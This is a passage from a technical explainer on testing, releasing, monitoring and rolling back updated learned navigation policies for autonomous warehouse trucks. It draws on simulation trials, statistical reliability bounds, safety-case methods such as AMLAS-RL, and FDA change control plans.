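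Regression tests check whether the new version can still handle situations that the old one handled. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate release through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and counts collisions and serious injuries. Waymo also compares simulated results with test-track runs of the same software. A truck maker's set could include reversing out of a dead end, braking on the ramp with the heaviest load and leaving a station where personnel detection is muted. Such a set guards well against forgetting, because it includes the rare manoeuvres every time, even if the latest logs contain none. It offers no protection in situations outside the set. If the developer keeps retraining until every test passes, the policy may also become better suited to the tests than to the vehicle's actual work.

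The tests need to record more than success and failure. At both training round 300 and round 440, one of the Idealworks policies reached its goal in 76 per cent of completed simulated runs and collided in the rest. Its average time to the goal fell from 12.2 to 10.2 seconds between those rounds because it was learning to drive faster. A developer who compared only success rates would have seen no difference between the two versions, although the later one would need more room to stop.

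The test set should also include route boundaries. When Abi Hana and colleagues first gave a learned policy a curved route from a conventional planner, the robot strayed from the route and entered restricted zones that the planner had avoided. Breaking the route into straight sections solved the problem in their trials, but a section can still deviate from the original route by up to half a metre and cut across the corner of a zone.

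### What simulation leaves out

A simulator can run thousands of trips overnight and put the truck in situations too dangerous to stage with people. Its results apply to the real truck only as far as it reproduces the truck's sensors, computer, motors and surroundings. Researchers call the difference between the simulation and the real world the simulation-to-reality gap. To narrow it, Xu and colleagues retrained their policies under disturbances, such as sensor noise and delays, that had lowered the policies' success rates. A developer can also test a changed policy under these disturbances.

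Small simplifications in a simulator can inflate a policy's success rate. Abi Hana and colleagues trained and tested one policy in a simulator that moved the robot exactly as commanded, and another in a simulator that modelled the wheels and their limited acceleration. In a simulated office, the first policy succeeded in 67 per cent of runs and the second in 58 per cent. In the warehouse layouts the difference was only one or two percentage points, so a developer who checked the simplification there would have thought it harmless.

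### The Idealworks and NVIDIA trials of October 2026

Abi Hana and colleagues ran the same policies in a building and in its digital twin, a simulated copy of the site. The robot was the iw.hub, a vehicle with two driven wheels. The learned policies navigated with a single colour camera and no map, and sent five to eight commands a second. The production system used laser scanners and a map, and sent 15 to 20 commands a second.

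The three learned policies were all frozen but differed in their training. NVIDIA trained the first, here called the general policy, only in its own simulated environments. Idealworks adapted the second, the twin-trained policy, with data from the digital twin. For the third, the photorealistic policy, the researchers added a second version of every simulated recording, which NVIDIA's image generator Cosmos had made to look like real video.

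Each system ran about 30 real trials per scenario. A trial succeeded if the robot came within half a metre of the goal and had almost stopped. It failed if the robot collided with something or exceeded the time limit, usually two minutes. The table shows the success rates in the real building.

| Scenario | Production system | General policy | Twin-trained policy | Photorealistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
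| Open floor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow aisle | 100% | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Stationary robots and dollies in the way | 100% | 6.7% | 54.8% | 83.3% |
| Other robots crossing the path | 100% | 71.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Distant goal out of sight | 100% | not run | not run | 100% |

In the last scenario, the photorealistic policy followed a route from a conventional global planner. The digital twin included every scenario except the one with moving robots, and the researchers ran each policy 300 times in each simulated scenario. The policies' results differed most clearly with stationary obstacles.

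| Stationary obstacles | Success in the twin | Success in the building | Collisions per run, twin | Collisions per trial, building | Protective stops per trial, building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | 51.3% | 6.7% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 20.60 |
| Twin-trained policy | 72.0% | 54.8% | 0.28 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Photorealistic policy | 71.0% | 83.3% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 4.41 |
| Production system | not run | 100% | not run | 0 | 0 |

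Abi Hana and colleagues consider the policies' ranking comparable between the twin and the building, but caution that the absolute success rates are not directly comparable. They could reproduce object positions and the robot's starting direction only approximately in the building, and they varied conditions more widely in the twin. The photorealistic policy's higher success rate in the building therefore does not mean that reality was easier than simulation.

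That order correctly put the general policy last, but the other two were too close to separate. With 300 runs each, 72.0 and 71.0 per cent are effectively tied, as are 0.28 and 0.29 collisions per run. In the building, the photorealistic policy reached the goal much more often, while the twin-trained policy had no collisions and fewer than half as many protective stops. Both differences are larger than chance would easily produce in 30 trials. A developer comparing the two policies only in simulation would not have known that they had to choose between reaching more goals and having fewer collisions.

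The collision figure for the photorealistic policy is hard to reconcile with its success rate. If every collision ends a trial as a failure, 0.24 collisions per trial means that at least 24 per cent of trials should have failed, but only 16.7 per cent did. The two averages may come from slightly different sets of trials. Even if there was only one collision for every failed trial, this policy did much worse than the twin-trained one.

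Fewer protective stops do not necessarily mean fewer collisions. When other robots crossed the path, the twin-trained policy averaged 0.75 stops and 0.10 collisions per trial, while the production system averaged 0.94 stops and no collisions. The photorealistic policy took 6.21 seconds to react to a robot entering its path, compared with about three seconds for the others. Testing in the twin could not have revealed this behaviour, because the twin contained no moving obstacles and did not record protective stops. The moving obstacles in the building were robots, so the trials don't show how any of the policies behaves around people.

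### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A developer can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some situations both in reality and in simulation, average the difference, and add it to the simulated result:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{simulated average} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in the paired runs}$$

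Suppose that a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated trips. In 60 situations that the developer also stages on the floor, it succeeds in 88 per cent of the simulated runs and 80 per cent of the real ones. Subtracting this difference of 8 percentage points from the 90 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 82 per cent.

The correction reduces the number of real trials needed only if the simulator predicts which situations go badly. In experiments with a robot arm, Badithela and colleagues needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, over 20 per cent fewer when it was 0.59, and no fewer when it was about zero.

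The correction also has to be measured on the version under test, so each update needs some real trials. In the Idealworks trials, the twin-trained policy did 17.2 percentage points worse in the building than in the twin. A developer who subtracted the same amount from the photorealistic policy's simulated score of 71.0 per cent would have predicted 53.8 per cent, but the real figure was 83.3 per cent.

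### Running beside the old policy

In this test, the new policy receives the truck's live sensor data and computes commands, but the old policy drives. The developer can see whether the new software crashes, misses its deadlines or misreads the sensor data. The log also records where the two policies disagree, so an engineer can look first at cases near people or at the entrance to an aisle that the old policy avoided.

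This test, like a comparison on recordings, can't show what would have happened after the first command that differed, including how people would have reacted. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason driving models can score well on recordings but drive badly. A comparison on recordings can also give a good alternative a lower score merely because the original driver chose differently.

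According to Idealworks' training records, the twin-trained policy learned to imitate an expert planner before reinforcement learning. On recorded drives, its speed differed from the expert's by an average of only 0.009 m/s. The expert always drove at 1.0 m/s, which made its speed easier to match. But when the policy drove by itself in two simulated layouts it had not trained on, it reached the goal in 69.3 per cent of runs and averaged 0.31 collisions per run.

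Research on cars shows the same problem in emergencies. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests with a stopped, an oncoming or a crossing vehicle, in which the learned driving models UniAD and VAD collided in 89 per cent and 93 per cent of runs respectively. Scores on recordings are more useful for comparing models of similar design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that Waymo researchers found that, within one family of models, errors on recordings and failures in driving fall together as data and computing power grow. This relationship does not hold between different designs. Routine retraining keeps the design the same, so a worse score on recordings is a reason to investigate, but driving tests are still needed even if the score improves.

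### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Instead of waiting for new trips, a developer can try to calculate from old ones how the new policy would have done. The simplest method gives more weight to logged trips that the new policy would have chosen more often:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, G_i$$

Here $G_i$ is the result of trip $i$, $\mu$ is the probability that the old policy made the logged choice $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would make it.

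Suppose the old policy sent 2 per cent of 10,000 trips through aisle B and the new policy would send every trip through B. Each of the 200 logged trips through B then counts 50 times in the estimates for the new policy, and the other trips do not count. Two hundred trips are enough for a reasonable estimate of travel time. But if a dangerous encounter happens in B once in 1,000 trips, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 200 trips contains one, in which case the estimated rate of dangerous encounters is zero.

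The method requires that the old policy sometimes made each choice the new one would make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which this condition holds but the relevant data are still scarce. A cautious maintenance crew almost always replaces a machine before it wears out, so replacements of worn machines, the data most needed to evaluate the new policy, make up only 4.2 per cent of the log by weight.

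A frozen truck policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation may not satisfy the condition at all. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies systems that rank items for users, finds that existing estimators fail badly on logs from such policies. It gets round this by using the randomness in users' clicks, but trucks have no obvious equivalent. The developer could collect the missing data by making the old policy try other choices, but the truck would then take the risk that the calculation was meant to avoid.

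The problem is worse for long trips, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. If the new policy is 1 per cent more likely than the old one to make each of the 600 logged decisions on a trip, that trip is counted about 390 times. A few trips can then determine the whole estimate.

Other methods avoid the multiplied weights by learning a model that predicts how well a policy will do, but they still need examples of failure. *RoboFQE* (2026) compared its method with two models that generate video of what a robot would do next. When the training data consisted only of demonstrations, which were mostly successful, errors for both video models exceeded 100 per cent on several sets of tasks. Adding less successful runs reduced the errors of all three methods. A well-run fleet logs many delays and protective stops but hardly any collisions, so its logs are much better for predicting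 travel time or congestion than injuries.

### How much a clean record proves

If a policy has a probability $p$ of failing on each trial, the probability that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 trials without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 10 per cent. The twin-trained policy's record of no collisions among stationary obstacles is therefore consistent with a collision on one trip in ten. It takes 300 collision-free trials to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

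*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* states two assumptions behind such calculations. The tester must recognise every failure, and each kind of situation must occur as often in testing as it does in real use. A near miss that nobody notices is counted as a success, and thirty trips on an empty floor are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform during the Christmas peak.

The trials must also be independent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot trials often share a set-up, an operator or an uninterrupted session. In the extreme case, if all the trials in a session succeeded or failed together, 30 trials in three sessions would count as only three, and the upper bound would be 63 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who cannot rule out such dependence may even lose confidence as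 successes accumulate, because a long run of successes may mean only that the tests resemble one another.

Comparing two versions can take more trials than developers usually run. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), research on robot arms and hands typically uses 10 to 60 trials, often without checking that the comparison is statistically valid. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Running both versions in the same situations helps, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. It also describes a test that scores partial progress and needs 18 trials, compared with 80 when only successes are counted. For trucks, the developer could score the smallest clearance on each trip, which is informative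 even if nothing goes wrong.

For events over time, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean hours, hence the three million hours needed to show fewer than one dangerous event per million. Consider an invented fleet of 50 vehicles that runs 16 hours a day, six days a week, and gets a new version every week. Each version drives

$$50 \times 16 \times 6 = 4{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

before the next one replaces it. If nothing happens, the bound is $3/4{,}800$, or about 6 in 10,000 per hour. At that rate the fleet would have three dangerous events in an average week. Reaching three million hours with a single version would take 625 weeks, or 12 years.

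Updating less often gives each version more driving time, but even a version used for a full year would be driven for only about 250,000 hours. Driving alone cannot prove a very low rate of dangerous events under any realistic update schedule, but test driving can still reveal the more frequent faults.

### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

After the tests, the operator can install the new version on a few trucks. Two trucks of the invented fleet would accumulate 192 hours of driving in a week. If no dangerous event occurs in that time, the upper bound on the rate is about one event in 64 hours. The operator therefore has a good chance of seeing a fault that appears daily, but little chance of seeing one that appears yearly.

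Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, consider it impractical to prove very low accident rates for cars by driving alone, and study how past safe operation can build confidence in future operation. The 3/n rule can guide how quickly a release grows. If the next stage has a tenth as many hours as the clean record so far, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number of dangerous events is about 0.3. If it has as many hours as the record, the bound is about 3. Going from two trucks to 50 in one step, after one clean week, raises the bound to about 75 for the first full week.

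Frequent events reveal a change much sooner. Suppose the old version averages 20 protective stops per truck per day. Five trucks would make about 600 in a six-day week, with a random variation of about 25 if the stops are independent. If the new version makes 720, the increase is clear within the week. The operator should compare these trucks with others running the old version that same week, since a busy season also causes more stops. A fall in stops also needs explaining, because the trucks might be using areas where detection is muted.

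Monitoring can also reveal that the site has changed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes a monitoring stage that checks whether the vehicle and its environment still behave as assumed. For a truck, these assumptions include how many people walk through each aisle, how hard the brakes work on the ramp and how closely the truck passes racks. If pedestrian traffic in an aisle doubles, the earlier tests no longer represent the work there, even if the policy has not changed.

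Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits how long a fault lasts but cannot undo an injury. The old policy may depend on an old map or cost layer, so the operator has to restore these with it and record which version each truck ran. EU law has its own rules on such records. If the packing station has moved since the last update, the previous version may also be unsafe, and the trucks should stop or slow down until someone has checked it. A truck should be standing still when it changes version, because the new policy may have led it into a situation that the old one never encountered.

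### What evidence can carry over to the next version

If each update invalidated the record of earlier operation, the weekly fleet would never have more than 4,800 hours of evidence. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this position. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. It is hard to work out, though, how much less the earlier record should count after a change.

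This approach depends on the reasons for believing that the new version is no worse than the old one. The reasons are strong if an engineer adds an independent safety monitor that can stop the vehicle, since the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one failed too. They are weaker if the engineer repairs a fault, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate what such a belief is worth. Let $\phi$ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, however good the old one was. Let $p$ be the highest acceptable probability of failure per trip and $\varepsilon$ a stricter target that the developers aimed for. If the old version has a practically endless clean record and the new one has made $n$ clean trips, the assessor's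 confidence that the new version meets $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\phi)(1-p)^n}$$

Before the first trip, the guaranteed confidence equals $\phi$, the assessor's trust in the change itself, and no amount of driving with the old version can raise it further. With invented values of $\phi = 0.9$, $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it reaches 95 per cent after about 830 clean trips. The 3/n rule, which ignores the old version, would require 3,000.

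If the assessor knows only that systems built by the new method are usually no worse than systems built by the old one, more good experience with the old version can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. This is because the new version is more likely to fall short of the old one if the old one turns out to be exceptionally good.

Retraining a navigation policy looks more like a repair than an added monitor, because it can spoil manoeuvres that used to work. A small change in the policy can also have a large effect on where the truck drives. The best source for $\phi$ would be the history of earlier updates, but 20 updates without a deterioration still leave an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the share of updates that do harm. Earlier updates are relevant only if the next one resembles them in its data and training method. Evidence about the scanner, brakes and fixed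 speed limits is much easier to reuse, provided the update does not change them and the truck still drives under the conditions in which engineers tested them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which an unchanged car has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In the example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work, so a truck maker cannot apply this ratio to a retrained policy.

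A failure should carry over as well, even after the developer has repaired its cause. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the old record, failure included, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again. Suppose a fleet with a target of one dangerous event per million hours has such an event after 100,000 hours. A fresh count would require three million clean hours after the event, while a count that includes the event would require about 4.6 million.

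### Why online learning leaves no point for release

All of these gates require a finished version to be held back while someone tests it. If a truck changes its policy after every trip, it will be driving with the next version before a regression test on the last one has ended. Statistical inference from the test results also fails, because, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and her co-authors note, it requires the failure probability to stay the same from the test to later use. If each version makes only one trip, and that trip is free of failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure probability per trip is 95 per cent. The fleet's 4,800 weekly hours are no longer driven under one policy, and trucks that learn separately would each need their own tests.

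A developer can make room for testing before release by separating learning from driving. The truck collects data and trains a candidate policy in the background, but keeps driving with the frozen policy until the candidate has passed the tests. This is an offline update, even if the training takes place on the truck, and the manufacturer can plan such changes in advance.

If the policy has to change while the truck is working, the developer can still test the fixed limits around it, for example by commanding the highest permitted speed and the sharpest permitted turn with the heaviest load on the worst floor. The operator can find out how often the policy drives the truck at those limits near people only by monitoring it after this has begun to happen.

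## The safety case for a policy that will change

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "this truck can carry pallets in Hall 3 without unacceptable risk to people working there". Narrower claims, backed by test results, calculations and inspections, support the main claim. The case also states its assumptions, such as how many people walk through each aisle.

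An update to the navigation policy invalidates only part of the safety evidence. The result of a brake test with the heaviest load still holds, but simulated trips with the old policy are weak evidence about the new one. The manufacturer can argue separately that each new version is safe, or it can argue once that every permitted version stays within fixed limits.

### Arguing afresh for each version

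In this form, the main claim applies to a specific version of the policy, such as version 12. When the developer trains version 13, an engineer goes through the case, marks the evidence that depends on the policy and replaces it with new results. This suits offline updates, because deployment of version 13 can wait until the engineer has finished. Frequent updates make the approach time-consuming. If each review takes three days, weekly updates require 156 working days of review a year, and reviewers will be tempted to copy the previous week's argument and change only the version number.

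Software might take over some of this work. Delgrange proposes building on safe policy improvement, a method that accepts an update only if it is an improvement in every model of the surroundings that fits the data so far. If traffic in a warehouse shifted and the safety margin shrank, a program using this method could reject risky updates. Existing methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. They also measure improvement by the reward the designer chose, so with the reward from the two-aisle example, the program could approve the move to aisle B.

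### Arguing from fixed limits

A case built on limits has to show that the truck stays acceptably safe under every policy that learning may produce. For the warehouse truck, it could rest on five claims:

1. The limits are complete, so any behaviour within them is acceptably safe.
2. Equipment that learning cannot alter enforces the limits.
3. Learning changes only the parameters on a list, within stated ranges.
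4. The operator detects a departure from the assessed behaviour before it does serious harm.
5. The truck can return to a known version.

Claim 1 is the hardest to support, because nobody can test for a hazard that is missing from the analysis. An engineer can look for gaps by programming the worst policy the limits allow and running it in a simulator. Suppose the limits are a speed of 1.5 m/s, a turn rate of 0.8 radians per second and a ban on certain aisles. The worst policy brakes while turning at full speed, which topples the cylinder from the earlier example even though the truck stays within all three limits. Adding a limit of 1.0 m/s² on the sideways acceleration $v\omega$ would keep the combined acceleration to about 1.41 m/s², just below the tipping threshold.

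The worst policy would also send trucks past the same workstation all day, or block the escape route from an aisle by sending a truck to each end. To rule this out, the manufacturer has to limit daily passes by each workstation and the number of trucks in each aisle.

These extra limits make claim 2 harder to support. A safety controller can enforce a speed limit at PL d from measured wheel speeds, but only the fleet manager can count trucks in an aisle. The fleet manager usually has no performance level, and neither do most software filters. The case therefore has to state what enforces each limit and how reliably. Weaker enforcement may be acceptable for the number of passes, because exceeding that limit for an hour adds little exposure, whereas exceeding a speed limit for one second can injure someone. To test the claim, engineers can command a violation of every limit from the navigation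 computer, disconnect sensors and try to overwrite the limits from the learning software.

Claim 3 works well for a few planner weights. In the earlier invented example, the local planner switches from a wide, slow pass to a close, fast one when the speed weight exceeds 1.33, so an upper bound of 1.3 prevents the switch. Other situations have other thresholds, and engineers have to test both ends of the range in many of them. The range must also be set relative to the version they originally assessed. If each weekly update could raise the weight by 5 per cent from the previous week's value, the weight could reach 2.65 times its original value after 20 weeks.

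When a network issues the speed and steering commands, a list of its parameters proves little, because nobody can tell which of its millions of values are dangerous. The claim can then be only that the update has not changed anything outside the network, such as the forbidden zones or the speed limits. A program can confirm this at each start by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents.

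Claim 4 fails if the truck's own sensors supply all the data, because a truck that fails to detect a person records neither a protective stop nor a near miss. Engineers can test the monitoring in a hall with no people in it. They install an altered policy on a truck, for instance one that passes dummies 20 cm closer than before, and time how long the monitoring takes to report the change.

Claim 5 needs a rehearsed procedure for restoring an earlier policy, as well as stored files. A truck that learns online changes its policy constantly, so it has to save copies at intervals. The right copy to restore is the last one that someone assessed, which may be months old and may no longer suit the site.

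If claims 1 and 2 were certain, the other three would be unnecessary, since every policy within the limits would be safe. But the limits may have a gap, and the other three claims restrict how far a policy can move into it and how long it can stay there. They cannot make up for poor limits, because a truck could injure someone on its first trip after an update.

### AMLAS-RL in six stages

AMLAS, published in 2021, is a step-by-step method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Imrie and colleagues developed AMLAS-RL at the University of York to adapt the method to reinforcement learning. They illustrate it with the simulated delivery vehicle whose reward included a small penalty for time in unsafe zones.

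1. **Scoping.** The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings, analyses the hazards and sets safety requirements. The example has three: to reach the goal before the energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and to limit collisions with an obstacle.
2. **Requirements for the learned part.** The team translates these into requirements for the policy. In the example they stayed the same, because the policy controlled the whole vehicle.
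3. **Data management.** A reinforcement learner generates its data by acting, so the team plans the training instead of collecting a fixed dataset. It also plans its internal tests, while a separate verification team writes a plan that the developers do not see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers choose the reward, train one or more policies, log their design decisions and run the internal tests.
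5. **Verification.** The separate team looks for situations in which the policy fails, and may also analyse a simplified mathematical model of it.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy within the complete vehicle and logs erroneous behaviour, including the sequence of situations that led to it.

When a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. The table shows the results from stages 4 and 5. For the last row, the verifiers used 5,000 trials to estimate the vehicle's probabilities of moving between simplified states, then calculated the results from those probabilities.

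| Test | Reached the goal in time | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from the simplified model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The developers judged their results good enough to hand the policy over. The policy then failed the first two requirements when the vehicle started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. The team therefore only describes how it would carry out stage 6 with a better policy.

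The passes are less certain than they look. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate just below 58 per cent. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be chance, since 250 trials cannot reliably distinguish 57.6 from 60 per cent. The requirement limits every trip to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average of 15.51, which can include many trips with 30 or 40.

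The requirement that the vehicle avoid the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it could mean that only one mission in ten has to be free of collisions. It probably means that at most one in ten may end in a collision, because the formula for the mathematical check uses 0.1 as an upper limit. The formula also reverses the codes for collision and arrival. The definitions give a collision the code 2 and arrival the code 3, but the formula requires code 2 in at least 60 per cent of missions and code 3 in at most 10 per cent, so as printed it requires most missions to end in a collision. The reported figures make sense only if the codes are swapped.

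Such errors matter in a safety case because every later stage builds on the requirements. Someone outside the team should restate each requirement in plain words and check that the formula matches. The limit also needs a justification. At 200 trips a day, even the verifiers' 5.4 per cent would mean about 11 collisions daily, so these numbers illustrate the method and should not be used as a standard for a warehouse.

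AMLAS-RL leaves open how to handle learning after deployment. It covers further training on the physical vehicle as part of development, and the team can return to stage 4 in response to the stage 6 log, perhaps to add a shield. But Imrie and colleagues do not specify which stages a changed policy must repeat or who approves it. A manufacturer could repeat stages 4 to 6 for each offline update, with new verification scenarios if the developers have seen the old ones. Under online learning, the developers never have a finished policy to hand over for stage 5. Imrie and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Bragg and Habli that covers safe reconfiguration and continuous monitoring of adaptive systems, but they describe it as high-level theory.

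### Updating the case from operating data

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system is in use. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim or assumption. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to use these indicators to find possible violations of their safety claims and to act on them.

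In aviation, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects indicators to the risk assessment inside the safety case, so that measurements can revise the estimated risk. Its example is autonomous aircraft taxiing. This is a research framework for updating an assessment, not an aviation authority's permission for software to learn in operation.

The same connection works for trucks. Suppose a fleet of 50 trucks operates six days a week, and its safety case assumes 20 protective stops per truck per day. The invented rate used earlier was one encounter in 100,000 in which the truck cannot stop in time. At that rate, the fleet should have about three such encounters a year. If monitoring shows 40 stops per truck a day, the estimate doubles to six, and someone has to decide whether that is still acceptable.

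| Indicator | Assumption it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stops per truck per day, by zone | How often trucks meet people in each aisle | The count falls because trucks use areas with muted detection |
| Near misses, such as passing within 0.5 m of a person at more than 0.5 m/s | The policy leaves people enough room | The truck's sensors miss the person |
| Highest speed in each zone | The speed limits and stopping distances hold | An average hides a few fast passes |
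| Filter interventions per 1,000 commands | The policy rarely proposes unsafe commands | The filter overlooks the obstacle too |

A trigger for returning to the old version has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a fleet normally has an average of two independent near misses a week. If the operator returns to the old version after four or more in one week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about every seven weeks. Raising the threshold to six reduces this to about once in 60 weeks. But if an update triples the true rate to six a week, the fleet takes 1.8 weeks on average to reach the higher threshold, compared with 1.2 for the lower one. If the fleet changes its policy every week, it will often have replaced the faulty version by then, and the operator will not know whether the next version has the same fault. The time between updates therefore has to be longer than the time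 the indicators take to show a fault.

Some events should trigger action without any statistics. If a truck touches a person or breaks a speed limit, a claim in the safety case has already failed, and the truck should stop. Other trucks running the same version may also need to stop.

Stopping or restricting a truck can require less authority than releasing a new version. Any worker may stop a truck, and monitoring software may restrict its speed or, once the truck is standing still, return it to the last assessed version. Only a named safety engineer should be able to release the new version again. That engineer should not be responsible for delivery times, because a faulty update can make the fleet faster, as the move to aisle B did. The release needs information from both the manufacturer, which usually knows the policy best, and the plant, which knows its people and layout best.

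### Planned changes to medical devices

Medicine already has a legal route for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for a device with AI into three parts. The first describes each change, how often it will occur, and whether it will apply to all devices or differ between sites. The second is a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install the update, with pass criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The August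 2025 edition keeps this structure.

Several details of the 2024 edition would suit a truck. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all within the device's original intended use. The tests compare each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor, which in a truck would guard against slow drift of the speed weight. If a version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install that version. Departing from the plan can make the device unlawful to sell, and changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation.

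FDA will consider plans for updates that software installs automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what such updates can change. It notes that these updates add complexity, and asks manufacturers to discuss them with the agency beforehand. An authorised plan can therefore in principle cover online learning, but the manufacturer must first convince a regulator that the boundaries are sound.

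The rules were still developing in 2026. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical regulators, extends the idea to medical software in general and asks manufacturers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of changes. It is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that Australia has issued draft guidance and that FDA's guidance for devices without AI is still a draft.

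Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in the 2027 fiscal year FDA aims to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. In August 2026 the agency also opened a discussion on generative AI in medical devices, including systems that may keep adjusting after deployment. The discussion paper sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses.

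A truck maker can copy the structure of these plans but not their legal effect. Much of an FDA plan's credibility comes from the regulator's power to reject it, whereas a truck maker usually declares conformity itself. IMDRF leaves manufacturers to ensure that their plans are compatible with self-certification in countries that use it. The truck maker could ask an outside assessor to review the plan, but the assessor's approval would not have the force of an FDA authorisation. EU law has its own provisions on planned changes to AI systems.

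### An example change plan for the truck

This invented plan covers a fleet of 50 trucks that learn a cost layer and one planner weight through offline updates.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Carrying pallets of up to 800 kg between the loading dock and assembly in Hall 3 |
| Permitted changes | Cost-layer values between 0 and 100; speed weight between 1.0 and 1.3; the same version for all trucks after the trial; at most one release every four weeks |
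| Fixed parts | Scanners, safety controllers, brakes, protective fields, speed limits, forbidden zones, planner code and reward |
| Tests before release | 400 simulated scenarios and 20 on the floor, compared with version 1 and the current version; clearance from people never more than 5 cm below that of version 1; no workstation passed more than ten times per truck per day in the digital twin |
| Failed test | The engineer records the failure and does not release the version |
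| Trial | Five trucks for one week, then the whole fleet if no trigger has occurred |
| Return to the last assessed version | After contact with a person or any breach of a limit; after two near misses in a week among the trial trucks, or six in the fleet |
| Decisions | Any worker can stop a truck; monitoring software can order the return; only the manufacturer's safety engineer can release a version, after hearing the plant's safety officer |
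| Records | Version on each truck, training data, test results, triggers and decisions |
| Suspension | A change to the layout, loads, floor or walking routes stops all updates until the engineer has reviewed the risk assessment |

Chance alone would trigger the two near-miss thresholds about equally often. If 50 trucks normally have two near misses a week in total, at least two among the five trial trucks and at least six across the whole fleet would each happen in slightly under 2 per cent of weeks.

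The plan would catch the earlier move to aisle B before release, because 200 passes of the packing station a day are far above the limit of ten. A developer who tested only for collisions and speed could have missed the move.

Testing both permitted changes together is important because each might seem tolerable by itself, but their effects can multiply. If a new cost layer doubles how often trucks pass people, and a higher speed weight doubles the share of those passes that are close, the number of close passes quadruples.

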